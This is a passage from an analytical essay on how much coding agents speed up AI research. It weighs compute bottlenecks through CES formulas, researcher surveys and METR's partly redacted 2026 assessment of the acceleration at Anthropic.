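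How much a shortage would slow AI research also depends on how quickly agents acquire research taste. A junior whom a company turns away in 2026 might have become a senior researcher around 2031. If agents can choose and interpret experiments well by then, the company may have little need for that person. If they can't, it will have fewer people for the work that most limits its research, and training more will take years.

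## How experiment compute limits the gain

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a month, and its staff used to program 100. With coding agents, they can program 300. The company still runs only 100, unless it buys more chips or reduces the compute each experiment needs. It gains by running the best 100 of the 300.

Experiment compute limits all three channels. A researcher who saves a day of programming gets an experiment ready sooner, but it still waits in the same queue for chips. An engineer who builds a new network in a week instead of a month still has to train it to see how good it is. Newcomers to the field bring more ideas to test, but they share the existing chips. The main exception is code that runs faster, because it lets the same chips run more experiments.

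OpenAI's researchers seem to have more experiments than chips to run them on. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips used for them fell by 59.2% in the following week. The number used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI's September figures for reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scored attempts). Researchers evidently had other uses ready for most of the chips, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

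### A production function for research

How much extra labour helps when compute is fixed depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is experiment compute and L is labour, including the work of AI agents. All three are measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other, and their elasticity of substitution σ is 1/(1 − ρ). In Kwa's formula, σ was instead the elasticity between coding and a researcher's other work.

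If ρ is below zero, labour and compute are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on the pace. At zero, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function and the ceiling disappears. Above zero, labour and compute are substitutes.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights (α = 0.5), compute stays at 1, and ρ is −0.2. If labour triples, L^ρ is 3^−0.2, or 0.803. The average of 1 and 0.803 is 0.901, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives 1.68 times the original pace of research. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^−5, or 32 times the original. The table shows the pace of research for other values.

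| ρ | σ | 3 times the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.73 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.68 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.63 | 2.45 | 3.92 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |

The value of ρ makes a fivefold difference to the pace of research with 100 times the labour, but with three times the labour, a little above Kwa's estimates for Anthropic, research is always between 1.5 and 1.73 times as fast. So over this range of ρ, people who disagree strongly about whether compute will stop a future acceleration should mostly agree about how much today's agents help. The weights matter more for small gains. If labour had a weight of one third instead of one half, tripling it at a ρ of −0.2 would make research only about 1.4 times as fast.

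The formula also shows why compute becomes more valuable as labour becomes plentiful. At a ρ of −1, doubling compute speeds up research by 33% when labour is at its original level and by 83% after labour has grown tenfold.

### Estimates from what companies buy

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for its research. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies can easily replace staff with compute, they should have used much more compute per employee as a result.

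Whitfill and Wu estimate that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58. At that value, a company would use about six times as much compute per employee if the price of compute halved relative to wages. Labour and compute would be strong substitutes, so fixed compute would not cap the pace of research. With equal weights on labour and compute, and compute held fixed, three times the labour would make research 1.9 times as fast, and ten times the labour would make it 4.6 times as fast.

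But the models that companies train have also grown so much that an experiment that was large in 2016 is tiny by later standards. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, which replaces the amount of compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. This suggests that they couldn't use staff in place of large experiments. The second estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

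The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need compute in general or experiments close to the largest scale. The data are too weak to show which is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

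That assumption especially weakens the estimate based on large experiments, because it makes the number of those experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The exact fraction wouldn't matter if it had stayed the same at each company, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Even its size in 2024 is unclear, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs.

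The estimate based on raw compute is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, σ fell from 2.58 to 1.49. When they calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, which would make labour and compute mild complements. With equal weights, the ceiling would then be above 300, too high to limit today's gains. The estimate based on large experiments stayed near or below zero in all these checks.

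### What researchers expect

Another way to estimate the limit is to ask researchers what they would do with much more labour. In March 2024, the research organisation Forethought interviewed five current or former researchers at leading AI companies for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). They imagined a company replacing each employee with 30 AI copies that were equally skilled and thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour. Its compute for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would have additional compute to run the copies.

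Most of the researchers said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. The researchers mostly estimated that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times faster. One expected three years of progress to take two years and 30 years of progress to take ten. Another expected 60 years of progress in three years.

With equal weights in the CES formula, 900 times the labour makes research twice as fast if ρ is −1, ten times as fast if it is −0.2 and 30 times as fast if it is zero. The interviews therefore rule out very little. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers were estimating overall AI progress, which comes partly from growth in training compute. Forethought found the five researchers through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Even the most cautious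 of them expected a gain, which is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero.

In November, OpenAI reported on a survey that asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. According to iXBT, 101 people responded.

The CES formula can turn these answers into a rough estimate of how much the agents speed up the team. With equal weights and a ρ of zero, a team that loses 30% of its compute works at 0.84 times its former pace, so agents that exactly make up for the loss must make the team 1.2 times as fast. The answer about headcount implies 1.29 times. At a ρ of −1, the estimates are 1.27 from the compute answer and 1.25 from the headcount answer, so they depend little on how easily labour replaces compute.

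These gains are well below the 1.8 that Kwa's method gives for Anthropic. The answers may understate the value of agents, because losing a third of its chips for three months could force a team to abandon experiments it has already started. They may also overstate it, since nobody had to make the trade. Respondents would give up a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips, which suggests they find compute scarcer. But the parallelisation penalty could also explain this, because the remaining colleagues would have less to coordinate.

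### The case for a low ceiling

People who think compute will hold back progress point out that machine learning is empirical. Researchers can rarely predict whether a change will help, so they have to test it. Better planning can make each experiment more informative, but only up to a point. After that, having ten times as many agents write experiments won't speed up progress. With a fixed number of chips, progress would even slow down, because later ideas tend to take more experiments to find.

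Researchers at Epoch AI estimated the ceiling using the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which is about 0.7. This corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and, with equal weights, a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100 times today's pace.

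Forethought thinks these figures exaggerate the bottleneck in AI research. The studies behind them usually cover changes of about a factor of two in the ratio of labour to capital, so using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold increase in labour is a huge extrapolation. They also measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI could provide better and faster ones too. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

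Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to zero. When a factory gets more workers, they may have to share the same machines at first. Given a few years, managers can redesign the work to make better use of the extra workers. Forethought argues that AI researchers could reorganise their work much faster. But some of that reorganisation would itself need experiments, for example to find out which small tests predict how large models behave.

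Forethought guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible if unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers could redesign every experiment. But the height of the ceiling is what is in dispute, so this reason is itself a judgement about the disputed question, and Forethought describes the essay as a rough note. The objections to using manufacturing data are stronger. They show that economists' estimates are a poor guide to the ceiling, which leaves it very uncertain.

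### Getting more from the same chips

How high the ceiling is depends on how much researchers could still improve their experiments. Forethought asked its five interviewees about four possible improvements. The table shows how many times faster they thought each would make the experimental part of a project. The estimates in the last column are for the whole project.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better design | Smaller experiments | Better allocation of staff and chips |
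|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5–2 | less than fixing bugs | more than fixing bugs | about the same as fixing bugs |
| 3 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 | 10–100 |
| 4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" | hardly any gain |
| 5 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 | 1.05 |

Faster coding helps most directly with small experiments. If a test uses a hundredth of the compute, a team can try 100 ideas with the compute that one full-size test would need, but somebody has to program all 100. The interviewees said that coding time, rather than compute, is usually the main constraint on small experiments. An agent that writes them quickly therefore removes that constraint. Large experiments gain less, because teams have normally already found most of the bugs at a smaller scale.

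The researchers' estimates of how much smaller experiments would help ranged from a 5% gain to a tenfold one. Small experiments are already standard practice, so the gain depends on how many of the large ones are unnecessary. One interviewee thought an AI doing research might have a better sense than a person of which ideas need a large test.

Stopping bad experiments early also saves compute. Suppose four out of five runs are useless, and an agent watching the results can recognise these after a quarter of the planned time. The average run then takes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.4, of its former compute, so the same chips can test 2.5 times as many ideas. Agents at OpenAI are already fairly reliable at monitoring runs. But some methods learn slowly at first and overtake the others later, so a team that always stops the slowest runs would discard them.

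Choosing better experiments could save even more compute. One interviewee thought that a few experiments provide most of the value, so a company that got better at recognising them would learn much more from the same chips. Another thought that good researchers already choose well, and that random variation in results limits how much they could improve. Agents can read far more of the literature than a person can, but OpenAI's staff think people are still better at picking promising directions.

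Some improvements don't need large experiments. Interviewees mentioned better prompts and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work. Fine-tuning also uses fairly little compute, and one researcher thought that a lack of talent limits it more than a lack of chips. With plenty of labour, a company could shift its effort towards such work. Forethought argues that this makes compute less of a bottleneck, because progress needs only one approach that isn't limited by compute. But that approach would have to produce large enough gains, and better scaffolding may not make up for a year without improvements to the underlying model.

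Research also reduces the compute that later experiments need. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many models of a given capability with the same chips, so it can run twice as many of last year's experiments. This helps only if researchers can still learn something from those experiments about the much more capable models they now want to build.

### A company with less time and fewer people

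It is hard to imagine what a company would do with thousands of times more labour, so *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* considers a company with far less labour than today's companies have. It compares three companies that have the same total compute but different amounts of time to use it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
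| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | a normal mixture | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after automating its research with AI systems that work 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp has an enormous number of chips, but its 800 employees have only a week to decide how to use them.

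Most people would expect SlowCorp to waste much of its compute, because its staff would barely have time to look at one set of results before planning the next experiments. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. If moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes research at least ten times as fast, then moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should bring a similar speedup. The essay's best guess for that second step is 20 times.

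The argument works only if going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is like going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, and it may not be. A week is an especially awkward length of time for people, who need days just to get started. To allow for the parallelisation penalty, the author also gives SlowCorp only five times fewer staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. A more serious problem is that today's companies may have a reasonable balance between labour and compute. If so, losing labour could slow them down much more than adding labour would speed them up. Similarly, a farmer who loses nearly all their water will harvest much less wheat, but 100 times as much water won't produce 100 times as much wheat on the same land.

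The CES formula shows how large this difference could be. Counting speed and numbers but not ability, SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, SlowCorp's research is 33 times slower than NormalCorp's, and AutomatedCorp's is 12 times faster. At a ρ of −1, SlowCorp is about 125 times slower, and AutomatedCorp is only twice as fast. Someone can therefore expect SlowCorp to fail badly and still believe that automation would add little.

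The author replies that today's balance is unlikely to be special. Research compute grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2025. If labour and compute were strong complements, the extra compute should have stopped helping long ago for lack of people to use it, but AI kept improving. This is a good argument against a very negative ρ for compute as a whole.

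But one commenter pointed out that researchers may lack experiments near the size of the largest models, and the number of those hasn't grown in the same way. If companies had gained ten million times more compute but could never run anything larger than AlexNet, they might well have run out of useful things to do with it. The same disagreement separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

### Ideas that work only at scale

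Small experiments can replace large ones only if an idea that helps a large model also shows some benefit in a small one, which isn't always the case. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. In the discussion of the slow-company essay, a commenter doubted that researchers could have invented tool use or reasoning models by experimenting only on models of GPT-2's size. Models that small may be too weak to show any benefit, however many experiments a team runs.

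Other ideas, such as the Transformer, help small models a little and large ones a lot. A team can sometimes spot this pattern by testing the idea at two or three small sizes and extrapolating. Faster coding makes it easier to run such a series of tests, but it doesn't help when an idea has no benefit until a model reaches a certain size.

Ideas whose benefits grow with scale may also explain much of the past progress in algorithmic efficiency. The Epoch AI essay describes a study that estimated that, at recent training scales, a modern Transformer is more than 20,000 times as efficient as an older type of network. Most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help more at larger scales. The other innovations in the study added very little.

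If this is right, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas comes from using a few old ideas with more compute. Faster coding can't speed up that part unless companies also train larger models sooner. But the evidence is weak. The study's largest experiments used about 10^18 operations, and it extrapolates five orders of magnitude to models trained with 10^23. The study also doesn't properly account for better data or later stages of training. According to Epoch's essay, models recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data may explain more easily.

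Forethought gives another reason to doubt that large experiments are essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. If these experiments were the bottleneck, improvements in algorithms should have slowed down, but measured efficiency rose steadily. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some ideas improve efficiency more at larger scales. As companies trained larger models, those ideas could have kept measured efficiency rising even if researchers found fewer new ideas.

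A company with highly capable AI researchers could also choose to train smaller models, which would let it run many experiments close to full size. The slow-company essay suggests a training run of about 10^25 operations, perhaps a thousandth of what the company could otherwise use in a few years. Giving up that much compute would be equivalent to losing a little over four years of progress in algorithms. Researchers would make that up in under three months at 20 times the normal pace, but they would need more than two years at twice the normal pace. The strategy therefore makes sense only with a much larger speedup than coding agents now provide.

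### When better chips don't help

Compute isn't always the scarcer input. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents carry out small research projects in 13 areas of computer science, from choosing an idea to finishing the paper. In eight areas, the experiments needed graphics chips. The agents first used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation chip. Zhang and colleagues then repeated these projects with one agent, Codex running GPT-5.4, on much faster H100s, with three attempts in each area.

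The papers' average score from AI reviewers, which could inspect the code and results, fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments. Across all three agents, about half of the 117 original papers had experiments too limited to support their claims. Some used a single small dataset, or ran a test only once when the result depended partly on chance. Faster chips would have given an agent time to repeat the test, but it would still have had to recognise that the test needed repeating.

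A small drop in one agent's score doesn't show that faster chips make research worse, and newer models may design better experiments. Extra compute should help AI companies much more, because their researchers supply the judgement that these agents lacked and often have more good ideas than they can test. It is harder to tell how close these companies are to the limit. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

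## The measured pace of progress inside AI companies

If coding agents speed up AI progress, a company that uses them heavily should now be improving its models faster than before. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves and rarely disclose how much compute or staff time went into them. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data in autumn 2026.

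### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks on the study, from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages that thezvi quotes, they held about 15 interviews with key staff and saw internal surveys, headcounts, spending on agents, test scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

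METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19, so Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

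METR also gave an overall judgement that takes other evidence into account. Most of its staff on the project think Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team still disagrees. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade.

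METR had reasons to expect a smaller change. Good ideas get harder to find, and much of AI progress has come from growth in training compute. METR reasoned that a company would probably have to increase its other inputs by a remarkable amount to double the pace without faster growth in compute.

Estimates of the acceleration have risen as the data has come to include newer models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the acceleration at 1.5 or more in September. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae reported that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic hasn't released. According to The Indian Express, three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

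These models also help show whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. A single unusually good model would raise the average growth for a year, even if its successors improved at the old rate. From the released models alone, one could argue that this happened with Claude Mythos and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. In thezvi's view, the unreleased models' scores rule that out. But three models are a small sample, and an estimate that rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in about six weeks could easily change again.

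METR also looked for anything that might stop further progress over the next 12 months and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. It isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If Anthropic's training compute triples every year, it contributes about the same improvement every year. Compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR found that it hadn't sped up enough to matter.

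Once training compute is ruled out, the remaining explanations all involve better methods or data. AI may have helped staff find these sooner, but Anthropic could also have done so by hiring more people, buying more chips for experiments or chancing on an especially productive approach. METR estimates that AI accounts for around 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae reported that METR considers this number very uncertain.

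The 80% figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. That fits what is known about Anthropic's use of agents, since code output per person was much lower then than in the second quarter of 2026. The index growth of 1.9 is an average over the whole year, so AI probably accounts for less than 80% of that growth.

Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its estimate from the public version, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hasn't seen the full text. The public version says that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. They would also be consistent with a smaller effect, because staff can tell when AI has helped them but can't observe how quickly the company would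 have improved its models without it.

Slow earlier growth could also make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period, when 13 would have been normal for a company with Anthropic's resources. Growth of 19 points a year would then be only about 1.5 times the normal pace, and the rest of the apparent acceleration would come from the slow earlier growth.

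METR cites the choice of tasks as a reason it might overestimate the acceleration. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and companies can train models directly on tasks of this kind. Models may therefore improve faster on the index than at "messy" work, where success is hard to define. For example, a model could become much better at repairing code that comes with tests without becoming much better at deciding which experiment to run next.

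METR also gives reasons why it might be underestimating the pace of progress. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, so an average over the year may understate the current pace. The index has also sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. These points make a figure above two possible, but they don't show how much of the change AI caused. Even if the pace has tripled, AI could account for a smaller share of the change than METR thinks.

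### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted material. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even people who have seen the evidence find it hard to interpret, since much of it has several plausible explanations.

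The redactions leave too little detail for outsiders to tell how much each of the three channels contributed to the acceleration. METR saw data relevant to all three. Surveys of uplift by team and counts of code bear on researchers' time. Records of how efficiently Anthropic used its chips, both in training and in running models, could show what faster code contributed. Headcounts, together with data on which staff were responsible for which advances, could show whether additional people made a difference.

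According to the public text, Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions matter less for now. METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", according to Scripps News. By this account, people still direct most of the work, but the channels aren't separated, because an engineer who uses Claude to write an experiment and one who uses it to speed up a kernel are both getting assistance.

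Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

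The concern about helping competitors is plausible, since they could use a detailed account of which methods worked. It is less clear why that concern would apply to a rough division of the gains, for instance between better methods and more efficient use of chips. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in what the public learned, because it was preparing to sell shares on the stock market later in November. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access to their data and free use of their models.

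We may learn more from later assessments. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems, under an arrangement separate from this study. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the company can't veto their findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may challenge in public. But the evaluators can't see model architecture, so they will find it hard to judge how much new network designs contribute.

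### The August risk report

Anthropic had been more cautious three months earlier in its August risk report, which covers February to July 2026. The report rated the risk from automated AI research as low. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in that rating than before, because models now did so well on its best research tasks that the scores revealed little about their limits. The report also said that AI made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

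METR also read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

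The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. In Cotra's summary of the July version, Anthropic reaches "dramatic acceleration" when it sees, or expects to see, capabilities improving at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

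METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and that the public report understated how much progress was accelerating. Shortly before METR published its review, Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that the company had already crossed it.

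Whether she is right depends heavily on the baseline. The policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR's overall judgement compares it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's growth in that period was unusually low, an earlier period could provide a higher baseline, and progress might not yet be twice as fast. But AI may already have been helping somewhat in 2025, in which case the rate without AI would have been lower and the true acceleration larger.

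### What staff say about their own productivity

In April, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported that Anthropic's staff felt about four times as productive with AI. Staff later put the figure at roughly six times with Mythos 5, and in October at about twelve times with the company's most capable internal model.

Taken literally, even the first of these figures would be remarkable. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* works out what a researcher uplift of 4 would imply. The essay uses Greenblatt's formula for the pace of research and assumes that better methods account for two thirds of AI progress, with growth in training compute providing the other third:

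pace of progress = ⅔ × (researcher uplift)^0.55 + ⅓

An uplift of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. If this were true, according to the essay, the predicted time until AI automates coding would shrink from four years to about 1.3, mainly because it would mean AI was already much more capable than assumed in the forecast.

According to the essay, this is very unlikely. Its guess for the uplift is about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. By the same formula, an uplift of 1.55 would speed up overall progress by a factor of less than 1.2. METR's estimate for October is well above this. But a low uplift in the spring is compatible with a much higher one in the autumn, because Anthropic had newer models by then and its staff were using them more.

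Part of the problem is that "productivity" can mean several things. Respondents could compare AI with everyone working faster or with having more colleagues, and extra colleagues are worth less because of the parallelisation penalty. They could also imagine redoing last week's work without AI, which would give far too much weight to "Cadillac tasks". Redwood Research criticised Anthropic for publishing almost nothing about how it worded the question or how long respondents spent answering it.

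The essay also questioned how Anthropic used the figure. The company estimated that AI would double the pace of overall progress only once staff had an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. An uplift of 5.3 would be enough in Redwood Research's formula, and the essay estimates that about 8 would be enough in the AI Futures Project's model. For Redwood's formula to give 40, its exponent on labour would have to fall from 0.55 to about 0.25. By October, the reported uplift was still less than a third of 40, yet METR judged that progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Either Anthropic had greatly overestimated the uplift needed to double progress, or its poll didn't measure a quantity that can be used in such a formula.

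In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had found that an earlier survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, the wording and coarseness of its questions, and the difficulty people have in judging their own gains accurately, which METR's first coding trial had also shown. The review also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. The later assessment suggests that this has been happening.

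More careful survey questions tend to produce smaller estimates of how much AI helps. In METR's survey, the median respondent said that AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. Looking back, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Anthropic's staff have better models and can probably use them more freely, so their gains may really be larger. But in METR's survey, asking about value instead of speed lowered the reported figure by at least a third, and Anthropic's informal polls may have mixed the two.

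### Working back from the pace of progress

Another way to estimate researcher uplift is to start from METR's assessment and run Redwood Research's formula in reverse. Suppose progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI alone would then make progress 1.8 times as fast. One third of normal progress comes from growth in training compute, which hasn't accelerated, so research has to be (1.8 − ⅓) ÷ ⅔, or 2.2, times as fast. That requires an uplift of 2.2^(1/0.55), or about 4.2. The table repeats the calculation for the other values that wouldn't surprise METR.

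| Overall pace of progress | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Pace of research | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 9.3 |

The central result is higher than the 2.5 that Kwa guessed from Anthropic's code output in the second quarter, but his guess is within the range. Staff may also have gained a lot between the spring and October. The twelvefold gain they reported is above the range. Under the formula, a gain that large would make progress about 2.9 times as fast.

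These figures depend on the exponent, which reflects how much labour matters for research. Besides 0.55, Redwood Research considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. If progress has doubled, the required uplift is about 14-fold with an exponent of 0.3 and threefold with 0.7. The reported twelvefold gain could therefore be roughly right if labour matters little, since a large gain in productivity would then have only a modest effect on progress.

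Cotra makes a similar calculation and gets an uplift of about 10. She assumes that methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift must be the square of that, between 4 and 9. She then adds an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, which Redwood Research's formula leaves out.

An example shows why this allowance can be large. Suppose each normal year of progress makes further improvements 1.5 times as hard, and growth in staff and compute normally compensates exactly. To double the pace of research at first, staff need an uplift of 4. After a year at the doubled pace, they have made two normal years of progress, so improvements are 2.25 times as hard, but staff and compute have grown by only a factor of 1.5. To stay at the doubled pace, they now need an uplift of 9.

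Cotra points out that her result is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported. This supports the polls only weakly, because she describes her estimate as very uncertain and the polls were informal. Her allowance for harder ideas also depends on how long AI has been driving the acceleration. If other causes produced much of the acceleration in late 2025, they also supplied part of the extra effort that harder ideas required, and today's uplift from AI could be lower.

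METR's assessment also provides some evidence about how much experiment compute limits progress. If labour and compute were such poor substitutes that ρ was −1, even unlimited labour would only double the pace of research in the equal-weights formula, and overall progress would be at most 1.67 times as fast. METR's central estimates imply that AI has already made progress 1.8 times as fast. If so, either compute limits research less than a ρ of −1 implies, or agents have made the existing chips more productive, for example by writing faster code. The evidence is too uncertain to rule out a low ceiling, because the true acceleration could be 1.3 or 1.5. But an acceleration of two or more would be hard to explain if fixed compute made extra labour almost useless.

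### How much research Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work with only limited human direction. The share was 26% in August 2026, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, a figure thezvi also cites in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. It was under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on how those models classify the work.

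The index measures who does the work and is a poor measure of how fast it gets done. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take up 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's law would still limit the uplift to 1.35 because of the remaining work. An uplift of around 4 would therefore have to come mostly from AI helping people with the other 74%. This agrees with what Anthropic's staff told METR about assistance, and with the timing, since the acceleration began months before Claude led any significant share of the research.

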